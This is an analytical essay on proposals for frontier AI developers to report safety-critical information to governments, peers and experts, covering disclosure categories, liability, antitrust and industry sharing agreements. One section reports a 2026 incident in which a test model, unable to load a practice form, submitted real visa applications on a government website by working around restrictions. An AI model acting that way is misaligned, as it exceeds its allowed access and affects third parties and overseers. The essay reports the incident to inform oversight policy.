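# Responsible reporting: sharing safety-critical information about frontier AI

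## The proposal and the argument for it

Responsible reporting is a proposal that companies building the most capable AI models should regularly share safety-critical information with governments, one another and independent experts. Safety-critical information is whatever a recipient needs to judge or reduce a model's risks. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) set out the proposal and the case for it in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*.

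Frontier models are highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A single model can write software, explain a laboratory protocol and draft a letter, and no specification lists everything it can do. People find out by testing it, and its developer tests it first. The developer also knows what data went into training, which safeguards failed during development and a good deal about how customers use the product. A government office or a rival company usually sees only the finished model, through an interface, and whatever the developer chooses to publish. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but the weights don't include the test results or the record of use.

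### Where the proposal came from

The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2024 and in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society that October. Its ten authors worked at universities (including Toronto, MIT and Oxford), at policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. Noam Kolt, the lead author, did the work at DeepMind. Some of the scheme's designers therefore came from a company that would be subject to it, which may help explain why they give so much attention to what developers stand to lose.

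Kolt and colleagues propose a policy design, but they ran no pilot and have no data on whether reporting makes AI safer. For support, they point to aviation, healthcare and finance, where reporting has a long history.

Some reporting on AI already existed in early 2024. The AI Incident Database, a public collection set up by the Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports of harm. In 2023 several leading developers had promised the US government to report their systems' capabilities and limitations and to let outsiders look for vulnerabilities, and some had promised the UK government early access to models. A US executive order that year added reporting duties. Kolt and colleagues found that existing databases left out anticipated risks, vulnerabilities, and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. They also thought the databases covered catastrophic risks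 too little.

This description of the database needs a small correction. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the database as it stood in March 2025, and they quote a formal definition of "incident" that includes "near harm" events. A "report" in the database is a media article, and a single incident may have as many as 58. The 4,743 reports they downloaded described 962 incidents. The complaint is still right in substance, because the entries come almost entirely from the press, and a near miss inside a laboratory is unlikely to reach a journalist.

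### The argument

Kolt and colleagues do not number their steps, but their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Managing the risks of frontier models requires current information about them.
2. Developers hold most of that information.
3. Governments, other developers and independent experts would act better if they had it.
4. The costs of reporting can be contained.
5. Therefore, developers should report it.

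Risk management depends on information, and the need for current information is acute with frontier models because their abilities often surprise even the people who train them. Legislators who lacked it left foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models, out of early drafts of the EU's AI Act. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) give another reason why the information must be current in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law-review article on the feasibility of the main proposals for regulating AI. Users can raise a model's capabilities after release by training it further, prompting it more cleverly or connecting it to other software, so an assessment made at launch becomes outdated.

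The same article also gives reasons to doubt that information about models is always what matters. In 2023 researchers at MIT reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots to obtain, within an hour, the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and of DNA-synthesis companies unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. They suggest that inspecting laboratories outside the industry's screening consortium might do more to prevent biological weapons than monitoring models would. The comparison concerned chatbots from 2023, and it weakens the premise less than it first appears to. Each new model has to be tested to find out whether it provides anything that an encyclopaedia doesn't, and Kolt and colleagues want this kind of test result reported.

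### Who holds the information

It is less clear that developers hold most of the information others need. Outsiders also find many failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a public competition whose entrants compiled over 60,000 successful attacks on models then in use from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The entrants found these attacks without waiting for developers to report them. Developers are also badly placed to see some harms, because these emerge only when another firm builds the model into a product and many people use it. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can predict which effects of a system are likely or how serious they will be.

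But the competitors were attacking released models and could see only their outputs. Ziosi and colleagues report that tests of this kind detect fewer risks than tests with deeper access. They add that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first. Public competitions cannot test these systems while the public has no access to them, and outsiders know little about how companies decide on such internal use.

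The premise therefore seems true of unreleased models, training methods and internal tests, but much weaker for harms that arise downstream. This is probably enough for the argument, which does not really depend on the word "most". It requires only that developers know something important that others cannot easily find out. Kolt and colleagues themselves claim only that developers have "significant access" to the relevant information.

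### What the recipients would do with it

The argument depends mostly on the claim that recipients would act better, since a report reduces risk only if it changes someone's conduct. Kolt and colleagues give reporting three goals, each achieved through a different mechanism.

One goal of reporting is risk awareness. Reports show how and where a safeguard failed, so people who have not experienced the failure can learn from it. The habit of reporting is also meant to make it normal to notice and admit mistakes. This is the most modest of the goals, and it requires only that somebody competent read the reports.

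Reporting is also meant to improve industry practice, both by informing developers and by putting pressure on them. A company that learns of a new danger from a competitor can test its own models for it, then revise its safeguards, emergency plans or customer screening. If outside experts can check what a developer says about the safety of its systems, a careless developer faces scrutiny and has a reason to spend more on safety. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that a legal duty to report the results of safety tests could deter companies from speeding up development at safety's expense. However, a few officials and experts reading reports in confidence exert less pressure than the public would, and the scheme keeps its most sensitive material confidential for good reasons.

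Regulatory visibility is the goal that concerns governments. Policymakers who don't know how a technology is built and used cannot choose sensible objectives for regulating it, let alone write standards. The conference version of the paper sketches what should happen when a report arrives. The government body consults its own specialists, such as those in national security or public health, asks the developer for more detail, and requests or conducts further tests. It may then recommend a change to the rules, such as a new threshold of computing power at which they begin to apply. For example, a report of a new capability for cyberattacks would lead to more testing by people who understand such attacks, some of whom work only for governments.

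### Whether reports change anything

Recipients could do all of this, but the evidence most often brought against the argument is that reports of AI incidents have so far produced very little. Ziosi and colleagues write that only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to any observable response or corrective action, and they describe a persistent gap between reporting and mitigation. They cite a study by Richards, Benn and Zilka for this, so it matters what that study counted.

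Since the beginning of 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have marked articles that contain a response to an incident. They define a response as a public, official statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. Richards and colleagues found that 5.8% of the incidents added since then had a marked response, as did 48 incidents in the whole database. These figures overstate how often companies respond, because 97% of the marked articles failed the editors' own definition when the researchers read them. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators, or a remark that a journalist had obtained from a spokesperson. Five were official statements that companies had volunteered, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had begun to publish racist messages within a day of its launch. In these cases the companies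 said they intended to learn, but did not say what they had learnt or what they would change.

This study is suggestive evidence at best about responsible reporting. Its sample is biased, since it comes almost exclusively from English-language media and a handful of contributors assembled much of it. More importantly, the study measured whether companies spoke in public after bad press, not whether they quietly fixed the fault. It also could not measure what a regulator does with a confidential report, because the database contains none. Kolt and colleagues want to send information to named bodies with the power to act on it, whereas a newspaper article is addressed to nobody in particular.

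Some details of the study even support them. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a company had harmed users of a system it both built and ran. Public authorities held the company to account in three of these, in some cases under existing trade or data law. The response to the other four was mostly insubstantial. Seven cases prove little, but the pattern fits the view that a report needs a recipient with legal authority. Richards and colleagues also describe a 2022 study in which Macrae identified twenty-four distinct sources of risk from the first pedestrian death in a crash with an autonomous vehicle. Macrae could do this because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Aviation, the favourite model for AI reporting, has specialist investigators as well as reports, but AI incident databases have nothing comparable.

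### Whether governments have the capacity

A stronger objection, which Guha and colleagues develop at length, is that the recipients may be unable to use what they receive. They call giving information to the public "disclosure" and giving it to the government "registration", so the governmental half of responsible reporting is mainly registration. Although the company collects the information, both are expensive if the information is to be true and useful. An agency needs expertise to know what to ask for. It also has to check the answers, which may take an in-depth audit, and pursue companies that do not comply.

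Their examples from other fields are discouraging. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record results in a federal database or face penalties that can reach thousands of dollars a day. Yet almost 55% of a sample of trials were in violation, and officials avoided punishing anyone. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their own uses of AI, but at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial scanning. An incomplete record can be worse than none if it reassures people. Staff are also scarce. The Justice Department's programme on civil rights and AI listed one attorney and a request for 24 full-time employees.

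Kolt and colleagues concede the point. They say a government recipient needs secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow, which will take considerable time and talent. They answer the objection by saying that governments should fund this capacity. They would also send reports to the agencies best equipped to handle them, such as a cybersecurity agency for cybersecurity matters, and have independent experts advise where officials lack knowledge.

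The reply is sensible, but it has a gap. Kolt and colleagues say their scheme could be introduced by voluntary commitment or by regulation, but they list government funding only among the regulatory measures. If developers begin voluntarily, as the paper suggests they could, reports might arrive well before government has the staff to interpret them. The argument is also somewhat circular, since one promised benefit of reporting is that better-informed policymakers will be able to obtain the resources they need. This need not defeat the proposal, because a small, competent office could make good use of a few early reports and cite them to argue for its own expansion. But the claim that recipients would act better still depends on spending that the scheme itself cannot secure.

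Despite their doubts, Guha and colleagues support reporting. Their first recommendation is a system of mandatory and voluntary adverse event reporting, through which regulators would collect accounts of what goes wrong in the development and use of AI. They recommend it because companies may learn of new risks that government is unable to identify, verify or act upon. Kolt and colleagues start from nearly the same premise. Guha and colleagues also say that such a system needs only limited technical and institutional capacity. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about verification elsewhere in the article, unless they mean that regulators need little capacity to receive reports but more to act on them. Critics and proponents therefore agree that government needs information, but differ over how much it must be able to do before the information is worth having.

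### What reporting costs

The remaining claim is that the risks of reporting can be contained. Developers fear for their trade secrets, reputations and legal position, and a report on a dangerous capability could help a malicious reader. Kolt and colleagues respond mainly by proposing limits on who receives which information and by offering legal protection.

Guha and colleagues identify two other drawbacks of disclosure rules. The first is that they burden small firms more than large ones, so they tend to protect incumbents. This matters less for a scheme limited to frontier developers, most of which are already large, though it would still affect newcomers. The second is that disclosure rules can make models less safe. If every release requires substantial paperwork, developers will update their models more slowly, and they often use updates to correct faults. How serious this is depends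 on when reports are due and how much they must contain at each release, and Kolt and colleagues do not specify the timing.

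## What would be reported, and to whom

Kolt and colleagues sort safety-critical information into three categories, and the category determines who receives it, an arrangement they call differential disclosure. Governments would receive everything. Other developers in the scheme and independent domain experts from academia or civil society would receive everything except the details of how a company builds and deploys its models.

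| Category | Contents | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical reports on the developer's leading models, with further detail on training, resources and capabilities; the architecture, computing power, data, human feedback and objectives of current and upcoming training runs; present and expected uses, with usage statistics | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests before and after release, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and bounty programmes (payments to outsiders who find flaws); incidents involving death, serious injury, critical infrastructure, the environment, cybersecurity or other concrete harm; near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development or power-seeking | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |
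| Mitigations | Alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as its developer intends), safeguards against misuse, safety evaluations and monitoring; security standards, screening of staff and customers, audits and internal reviews, including cases where these failed or the developer did not adopt them | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |

The entry on failed or missing procedures is the most demanding, because a developer would have to tell its competitors where its own safeguards had failed. Other entries would require little new reporting, since by 2024 the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini were already reporting some of this information.

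### The lists for cybersecurity and biology

Kolt and colleagues fill in the table for two fields where models may have dual-use capabilities, abilities that serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

In cybersecurity, only governments would learn where a developer's data centres are, what hardware and software it used for a training run, which of those components have known vulnerabilities, and why it uses them anyway. All three recipients would get the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), full accounts of any theft or leak of a model's weights, and evidence that a model can discover software flaws, write malware or copy itself. The mitigations include encryption, access controls, software patching and backups.

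In biology, only governments would see which biological data the model was trained on, how the developer improved particular biological skills, and who the intended users are. All three recipients would learn whether the model can help someone obtain or make a dangerous pathogen, and how much more it helps than methods that don't involve AI. The mitigations include leaving hazardous papers out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain tasks, and checking the identity of users who want access to sensitive capabilities.

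These lists divide information mainly by commercial value and much less by danger. Results from tests of a model's general skill at designing experiments go only to governments, because a competitor could learn from them how good the product is. Results on whether the model can explain how to synthesise a pandemic pathogen are more dangerous, yet they go to competitors and outside experts as well as governments, because other developers may be about to train a model with the same ability and need the warning. It is also odd that only governments receive the list of known software vulnerabilities, since other developers probably use some of the same components and would benefit from it.

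### Who qualifies to receive reports

A government body that receives reports needs information security, technical competence, the capacity to respond and independence, by which Kolt and colleagues mean having reasons to act on reports systematically and impartially. Few agencies are likely to have all four, so it makes sense to divide reports among agencies by subject, as the paper suggests. A developer could also tell only some government bodies about a dangerous capability. This would limit leaks, but someone in government would still have to combine the information held by different agencies, and the paper does not assign that job.

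Independent experts must also be able to keep information secure. They need significant expertise in a field relevant to the risk, preferably one where government lacks it, and what Kolt and colleagues call a security mindset. This is the habit of looking for ways a system, or the setting in which people use it, could fail or be exploited. The experts receive roughly what participating developers receive and advise governments on what developers should report.

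Participating developers qualify to receive reports by contributing information of their own, a rule that Kolt and colleagues call reciprocity. The paper suggests that all developers of frontier models could take part, including those that release their models' weights. It recommends secure channels between sender and recipient but does not make a developer's own security a condition of receiving reports. Given what the biology list contains, this looks like an oversight, and the requirement that applies to experts could easily apply to developers too.

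### Techniques that fit two categories

Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap and that they have no precise definition to separate them. They give the example of alignment techniques. Many developers train models with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This method is a mitigation because it can teach a model to refuse a request for malware, but it is also part of the developer's commercial know-how because it makes the model more helpful and easier to sell. In the table, human feedback and training objectives go to governments only, while a "detailed explanation of alignment techniques" goes to all three recipients.

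The list of biological papers used in training has the same problem. It is meant for governments, but the decision to include or exclude papers on dual-use biology counts as a mitigation, so competitors would learn of that decision.

Kolt and colleagues write that an incident report would describe the hazardous use of a system without disclosing its architecture, training methods, computing power or data. A developer could treat an alignment technique similarly, telling everyone what it achieves and where it fails, but giving the full method only to governments. This works well for warnings but badly for mitigations, because another company can't adopt a safeguard if it knows only the results. Kolt and colleagues want developers to share methods of preventing misuse, so they probably have to accept that some commercially useful knowledge will go to competitors. They don't specify how much,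 and a developer that wanted to share little could classify almost any technique as a capability.

### The visa applications of 2026

An incident from 2026 shows how the categories might work in practice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had compromised its systems.

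Anthropic gave the public account in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The paper describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its examples, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked it not to. It wrote that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

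Neither Kolt and colleagues nor Anthropic has sorted this incident into the 2024 categories, so the sorting below is an independent reading of the paper's table.

| Item in the report | Category | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| The test model's architecture, computing power, training data and objectives | Development and deployment | Governments only |
| Plans for releasing the model, and its intended users | Development and deployment | Governments only |
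| The task, the practice form that failed to load and the model's move to the live site | Risks and harms | All three |
| The number, dates and outcome of the applications | Risks and harms | All three |
| How many test runs there were, and in how many the model did this | Risks and harms | All three |
| The agency's name and any weakness in its website | Risks and harms | All three on a literal reading, though governments only would be safer |
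| The discovery in late September, months after the first application | Mitigations, as a case of monitoring that worked too slowly | All three |
| New limits on internet access and new monitoring software | Mitigations | All three |
| Any retraining meant to stop the model from working around obstacles | Both mitigations and development | Governments; unclear for the others |

Most of the report would go to everyone and would contain more than Anthropic published. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't say how many incidents it had found or in what share of test runs they occurred. Without these figures, another developer can't tell whether to expect the same behaviour once in a hundred runs or once in a million.

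Retraining is the difficult item. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence": when the model cannot finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The company thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But users set ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on alignment training and on classifiers, programs that screen for unwanted behaviour. It could describe a classifier to competitors as a plain safeguard. The training is harder to describe that way, because persistence also makes a model good at long tasks, and a method that removes the harmful kind while keeping the useful kind would be very valuable commercially.

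The scheme could also expose the agency's name, because Kolt and colleagues want incident records to include the "actors involved". Their reasons for restricting information mostly concern the developer's own secrets, and they have no rule to protect a third party whose website turns out to be vulnerable. They also don't make the affected party a recipient of reports. The State Department would probably hear of the incident because it is part of a government. According to Rijo, though, another of Anthropic's cases involved a flaw on a university's server. Under the 2024 scheme nobody would have to tell the university, because it is not a government, a developer or an adviser on AI risk.

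### What should trigger a report

Kolt and colleagues leave open when developers should report. Reports could be due at a fixed time, such as a set number of days before or after a model's release, or when a model reaches a certain threshold of capability or risk. They note that a threshold may be harder to define, and also ask whether governments should receive reports at different times from everyone else.

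A release date is easy to check, but developers often use their most advanced models internally first, as Ziosi and colleagues observed, and a model in internal use may have no release date for months. A capability threshold follows the danger more closely, but the developer is usually the one who measures the capability, so a company that tests late would report late. The 2023 US executive order avoided this problem by applying its reporting duties to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but it only roughly indicates what the model will be able to do.

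The visa applications fit neither option. Anthropic was still testing the model, and filling in a web form doesn't really count as a dangerous capability. Incidents need their own reporting trigger, and it matters a lot whether the deadline runs from the incident or from its discovery. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, about five months after the first application but probably no more than two and a half weeks after the company discovered the problem. A deadline that runs from discovery is fairer to the developer, which can't report what it doesn't know. But it gives companies little reason to look harder for problems, so it would have to come with some duty to monitor.

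Each kind of information should probably have its own reporting trigger. Governments could receive development information on a fixed schedule, test results when a model crosses a threshold and before its release, and incident reports within a set time of discovery. The 2024 paper does not rule this out.

### Dividing information by hazard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed another way to decide who sees which information. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers only tests of what models can do in biology. Because true information can help someone cause harm, a danger known as an information hazard, it recommends sharing information more widely only where there is high confidence that this will not happen.

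Developers would publish the first tier of information, which includes the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. They would share the second tier with trusted networks, which may include government agencies, researchers, other developers and important suppliers. This tier contains detailed methods and full threat models, meaning accounts of how an attacker might proceed. The third tier covers training data, private datasets and specific vulnerabilities. Only those who need this information for a decision would see it, such as the model's developer or a national security agency. A developer might share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

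The trusted networks resemble the three recipients that Kolt and colleagues chose in 2024, but the tiers also give some information to the public, whereas Kolt and colleagues send their reports only to selected bodies. Government, however, loses its automatic right to everything, because in the third tier it receives information only "when appropriate". The brief reflects the thinking of the companies that would be disclosing, and this limit on government access suits them.

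The tier can also change with the result. If a test shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want the developer to publish more, so that others can check the claim. If a test shows that the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is prudent, but once outsiders know the practice, they can infer from an unusually short report that the developer may have found a dangerous ability.

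For biology, the tiers seem the better guide to what competitors and outside experts should see, since a pathogen protocol is dangerous whoever owns it. The 2024 categories are better at protecting trade secrets and ensuring that government is informed. A reporting scheme could combine the two by sorting information into the 2024 categories, then removing hazardous details from the copies sent to developers and experts.

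### Sharing and reporting in one scheme

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse, and questions whether a single scheme should cover them all. Information sharing is a continuing, two-way exchange of safety knowledge, and is usually voluntary. Incident reporting is a formal, usually compulsory notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the work of containing an ongoing incident and recovering from it.

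Kolt and colleagues combine information sharing with something close to incident reporting. Developers would share test results and safeguards with each other. They would also report incidents, but competitors and experts would receive the records too, and the paper sets no precise threshold for what counts as an incident. It says much less about response.

The main benefit of putting incidents and near misses in one category is that the government learns about near misses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that events too minor for a formal report are generally better suited to voluntary sharing. The visa applications might well have been such an event, because nobody processed them and no system was compromised. Under a narrow definition of an incident, Anthropic could have discussed them with other companies and told no official. Under the 2024 scheme, reports of incidents and near misses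 go to the same recipients, so it doesn't matter which the applications were. A government body could also read the account alongside what it knew about the model's training and planned release, which might help it judge whether the failure was likely to recur.

The main loss is candour, because companies share early and uncertain findings only if they trust the recipient. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing can trigger regulatory duties. In the 2024 scheme, every finding that a developer shares with its peers also goes to the government, which may have the power to punish the developer. The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow definition of an incident, since they would have to file the reports. But their argument doesn't depend on that interest, and Kolt and colleagues themselves expect fear of liability to discourage both reporting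 and rigorous testing.

A combined scheme also makes it harder to tell when a developer has failed to comply. An authority can enforce a duty to report a defined event within a defined time more easily than a general duty to be forthcoming about risks. The Frontier Model Forum adds that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes the reports hard to compare, and that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials may miss the serious cases. Kolt and colleagues could keep their three categories and still answer much of this criticism by defining a small set of events that developers must report quickly and leaving the rest to regular exchange. Even for those events, a first notice would have to be brief. The Forum cautions against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, and Anthropic was still reviewing transcripts when it published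 its account in October.

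## Why developers hold back, and the remedies proposed

Many people who work on AI security want more sharing. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs. Systems for sharing threat information, incident reports and security lessons ranked second in importance, after a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The paper names antitrust law, liability and contracts as barriers to sharing.

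Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hold back for four reasons. They could lose trade secrets, damage their reputations, expose themselves to lawsuits, or end up being the only ones reporting. The paper offers a remedy for each, as well as measures against false reports and leaks. Most of these remedies work only partly, and some interfere with each other.

### Trade secrets

Competitors can learn from a report how a new model works or what customers do with it. Differential disclosure is meant to prevent this by sending details of training and deployment only to governments. Techniques that are both safeguards and selling points are hard to sort, and the approach also has two gaps.

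Companies may not trust even governments with their secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Its example is the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no verification system. Some secrets also belong to somebody else. An incident log may contain a customer's data, which the developer has promised by contract to keep confidential. Choosing the recipients carefully does not release the developer from that promise.

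### Reputation

A developer that reports its near misses may look more dangerous than a rival that hides them. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose removing the developer's name from some reports before other developers and experts see them. Governments would still receive the name if they can keep it secure.

The paper acknowledges that readers may be able to infer the developer from the evaluations it ran. Companies design many of their own tests and publish papers about them, so a description of a test can identify the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. This protects the source but removes details that other companies could learn from. The category "unauthorised action during testing", for example, could describe an incident at any developer. Describing the visa applications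 as "submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load" would help another company check its own tests, but anyone who follows the news would know whose model it was.

Anonymity also makes reciprocity harder to enforce, because somebody has to know who contributed what to exclude those who contribute nothing. A government office or an industry body could keep that record, but developers would then have to trust the record keeper as much as they trust the recipients.

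### Legal liability

A candid incident report is useful to anyone who wants to sue the developer, because it records what the company knew and when, and may concede that a safeguard failed. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, legal provisions that would protect companies from liability arising from their participation in reporting, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. This protection needs legislation, so developers who begin reporting voluntarily would have to do so without it.

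The value of this protection also depends on what "arising from participation" covers. Suppose a customer uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the developer reports this. On a narrow reading, the hospital can still sue over the break-in and use the report as evidence, so the developer gains very little. On a broad reading, the developer escapes the claim by reporting, and the hospital bears the loss. A compromise would bar the report as evidence but let the hospital prove its case from other evidence. Reporting would then leave the developer in roughly the same position as staying silent, which is probably as much as a reporting law should offer.

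*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conditional safe harbour, in which a company can receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Certain serious or bad-faith cases are excluded. These conditions suit regulators' penalties better than victims' claims, because victims have suffered the same loss however diligent the company was.

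A duty to disclose test results may also lead some developers to test less rigorously so that they have less to disclose, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A general safe harbour does little to prevent this, because a bad result can still delay a launch or attract a regulator's attention. Conditional protection works better, since a company that never looked for faults could not qualify. Requiring the tests themselves is more reliable, but then somebody has to decide which tests are good enough.

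### Aviation's protections

Aviation is the usual precedent for combining protection with a duty to report. Under Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, people in the industry must report some safety occurrences and may report others. The regulation requires reports to be de-identified and a "just culture", in which staff are punished for gross negligence or wilful violations but not for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the regulation to show that a reporting duty is compatible with non-punitive treatment, and suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI Act.

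Showing that the protection is compatible with the duty to report leaves open how many more reports it brings in than the duty alone would. A legislator would most want to know this before giving up the power to punish.

Another difference is that just culture mainly reassures individuals, such as a pilot who has misread an instrument and fears for their job, while Kolt and colleagues want to reassure companies, which can take legal advice and decide as a matter of policy what to disclose. The closest equivalent in AI would be protection for an engineer who reports a failed safeguard. Such an engineer might well respond as pilots do, but that doesn't mean the engineer's employer would respond the same way to protection for companies.

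Anonymity is easier in aviation too. Many crews fly the same type of aircraft for many airlines, so a report without names and dates could have come from any of them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each builds its own, so a report is easier to trace to its source. The aviation precedent therefore supports non-punitive treatment of staff fairly well, but it supports anonymous reports from frontier developers much less.

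### Antitrust law

Companies that exchange information with rivals also have to consider antitrust law, which Kolt and colleagues do not discuss. Felstead (2025) explains the US law in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

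Exchanging information can create antitrust problems even without a formal agreement, because companies that know each other's prices, release dates or product plans can compete less hard without discussing it. Felstead still thinks that sharing incident reports and testing one another's models are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason.

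Differential disclosure also helps here, because it keeps information about upcoming training runs and planned uses from competitors. Some risk remains, because rivals who saw test results for an unreleased model would learn that a launch may be near, and they would learn more from access to the model itself.

The antitrust risk is much greater if developers agree on how to respond to a warning. Suppose one company tells four others about a dangerous capability, and each independently decides to delay its next model. Section 1 is unlikely to apply because they made no agreement. If the five had promised in advance to pause together, a court could treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it per se.

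The disputes of 2026 concerned such slowdowns. Subscribers sued four developers for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Neither dispute shows that exchanging safety information is illegal, though both may make company lawyers more cautious about it.

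Caution is the real obstacle, in Felstead's account. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think. Felstead suggests several remedies:

- **A wider research exemption.** Under a 1993 statute, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and partners who notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The statute probably covers joint safety testing already, but not agreed pauses.
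- **A new exemption for sharing.** A 2015 statute lets companies exchange information about cybersecurity threats without violating antitrust law. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would do the same for risks from frontier models.
- **New guidance.** The agencies could say which kinds of safety work they regard as lawful. They could do this quickly, but the guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could change it.

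Guidance is probably enough for responsible reporting. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a practising lawyer, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The companies' behaviour also suggests this, since six of them signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025, only three months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines.

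### Reporting alone

Developers may also fear being the only ones to report, since their rivals would learn from their failures without risking anything themselves. One proposed remedy is reciprocity, under which only developers who contribute information receive it.

The rule can fail, as in this invented example. Five developers are considering a scheme, and contributing would place a burden of 10 on each in staff time and commercial risk. An ordinary developer values the information from each of the other four at 3, so it would receive 12 and is willing to join. The leading developer already knows most of what the others could tell it and values each contribution at only 1. It would receive 4, so it stays out, although its information matters most. Each ordinary developer would then receive only 9 from its three remaining partners, which is less than the burden of joining.

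Reciprocity attracts the developers with the most to learn, rather than the leading developers whose information a reporting scheme needs most. Leading developers may have other reasons to take part, such as goodwill with regulators or the fear that a rival's accident would harm the whole industry.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers commit collectively in advance and back the promise with something like a bond. Each developer would pay a sum before joining and get the money back gradually, as long as it took part in good faith.

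In another invented example, the bond weakens as it is repaid. A developer deposits 40, which the scheme repays in four instalments of 10. If hidden incidents are always discovered, a developer that hides one stands to lose 40 at the start, but only 10 after the third repayment. At that point, it would lose less by hiding an incident than by reporting it and losing 15 to bad publicity. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the expected loss from hiding the incident is only 10 even at the start, so hiding it is already the less expensive choice.

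A permanent deposit would stop the decline, but it would not make hidden incidents easier to find. The paper also leaves open who would hold the money and who would judge good faith. If members judged one another, they could use the bond against a competitor.

### Voluntary sharing so far

The best test of voluntary exchange is the March 2025 agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All six members signed it. The Forum had received its mandate to set up secure sharing in July 2023 and spent about a year defining the scope with its members' experts and lawyers.

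The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards;
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them;
- "capabilities of concern", those that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year promising and wrote that sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and had helped produce practical resources against misuse. It did not identify the improvements or say how often members had shared information.

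The agreement shows that leading developers will join an exchange, contrary to the pessimistic example above, but not how much they contribute. Sharing is voluntary, so a member could presumably gain goodwill by signing and then share little. Governments were not part of the pilot, although the Forum is exploring how to include them.

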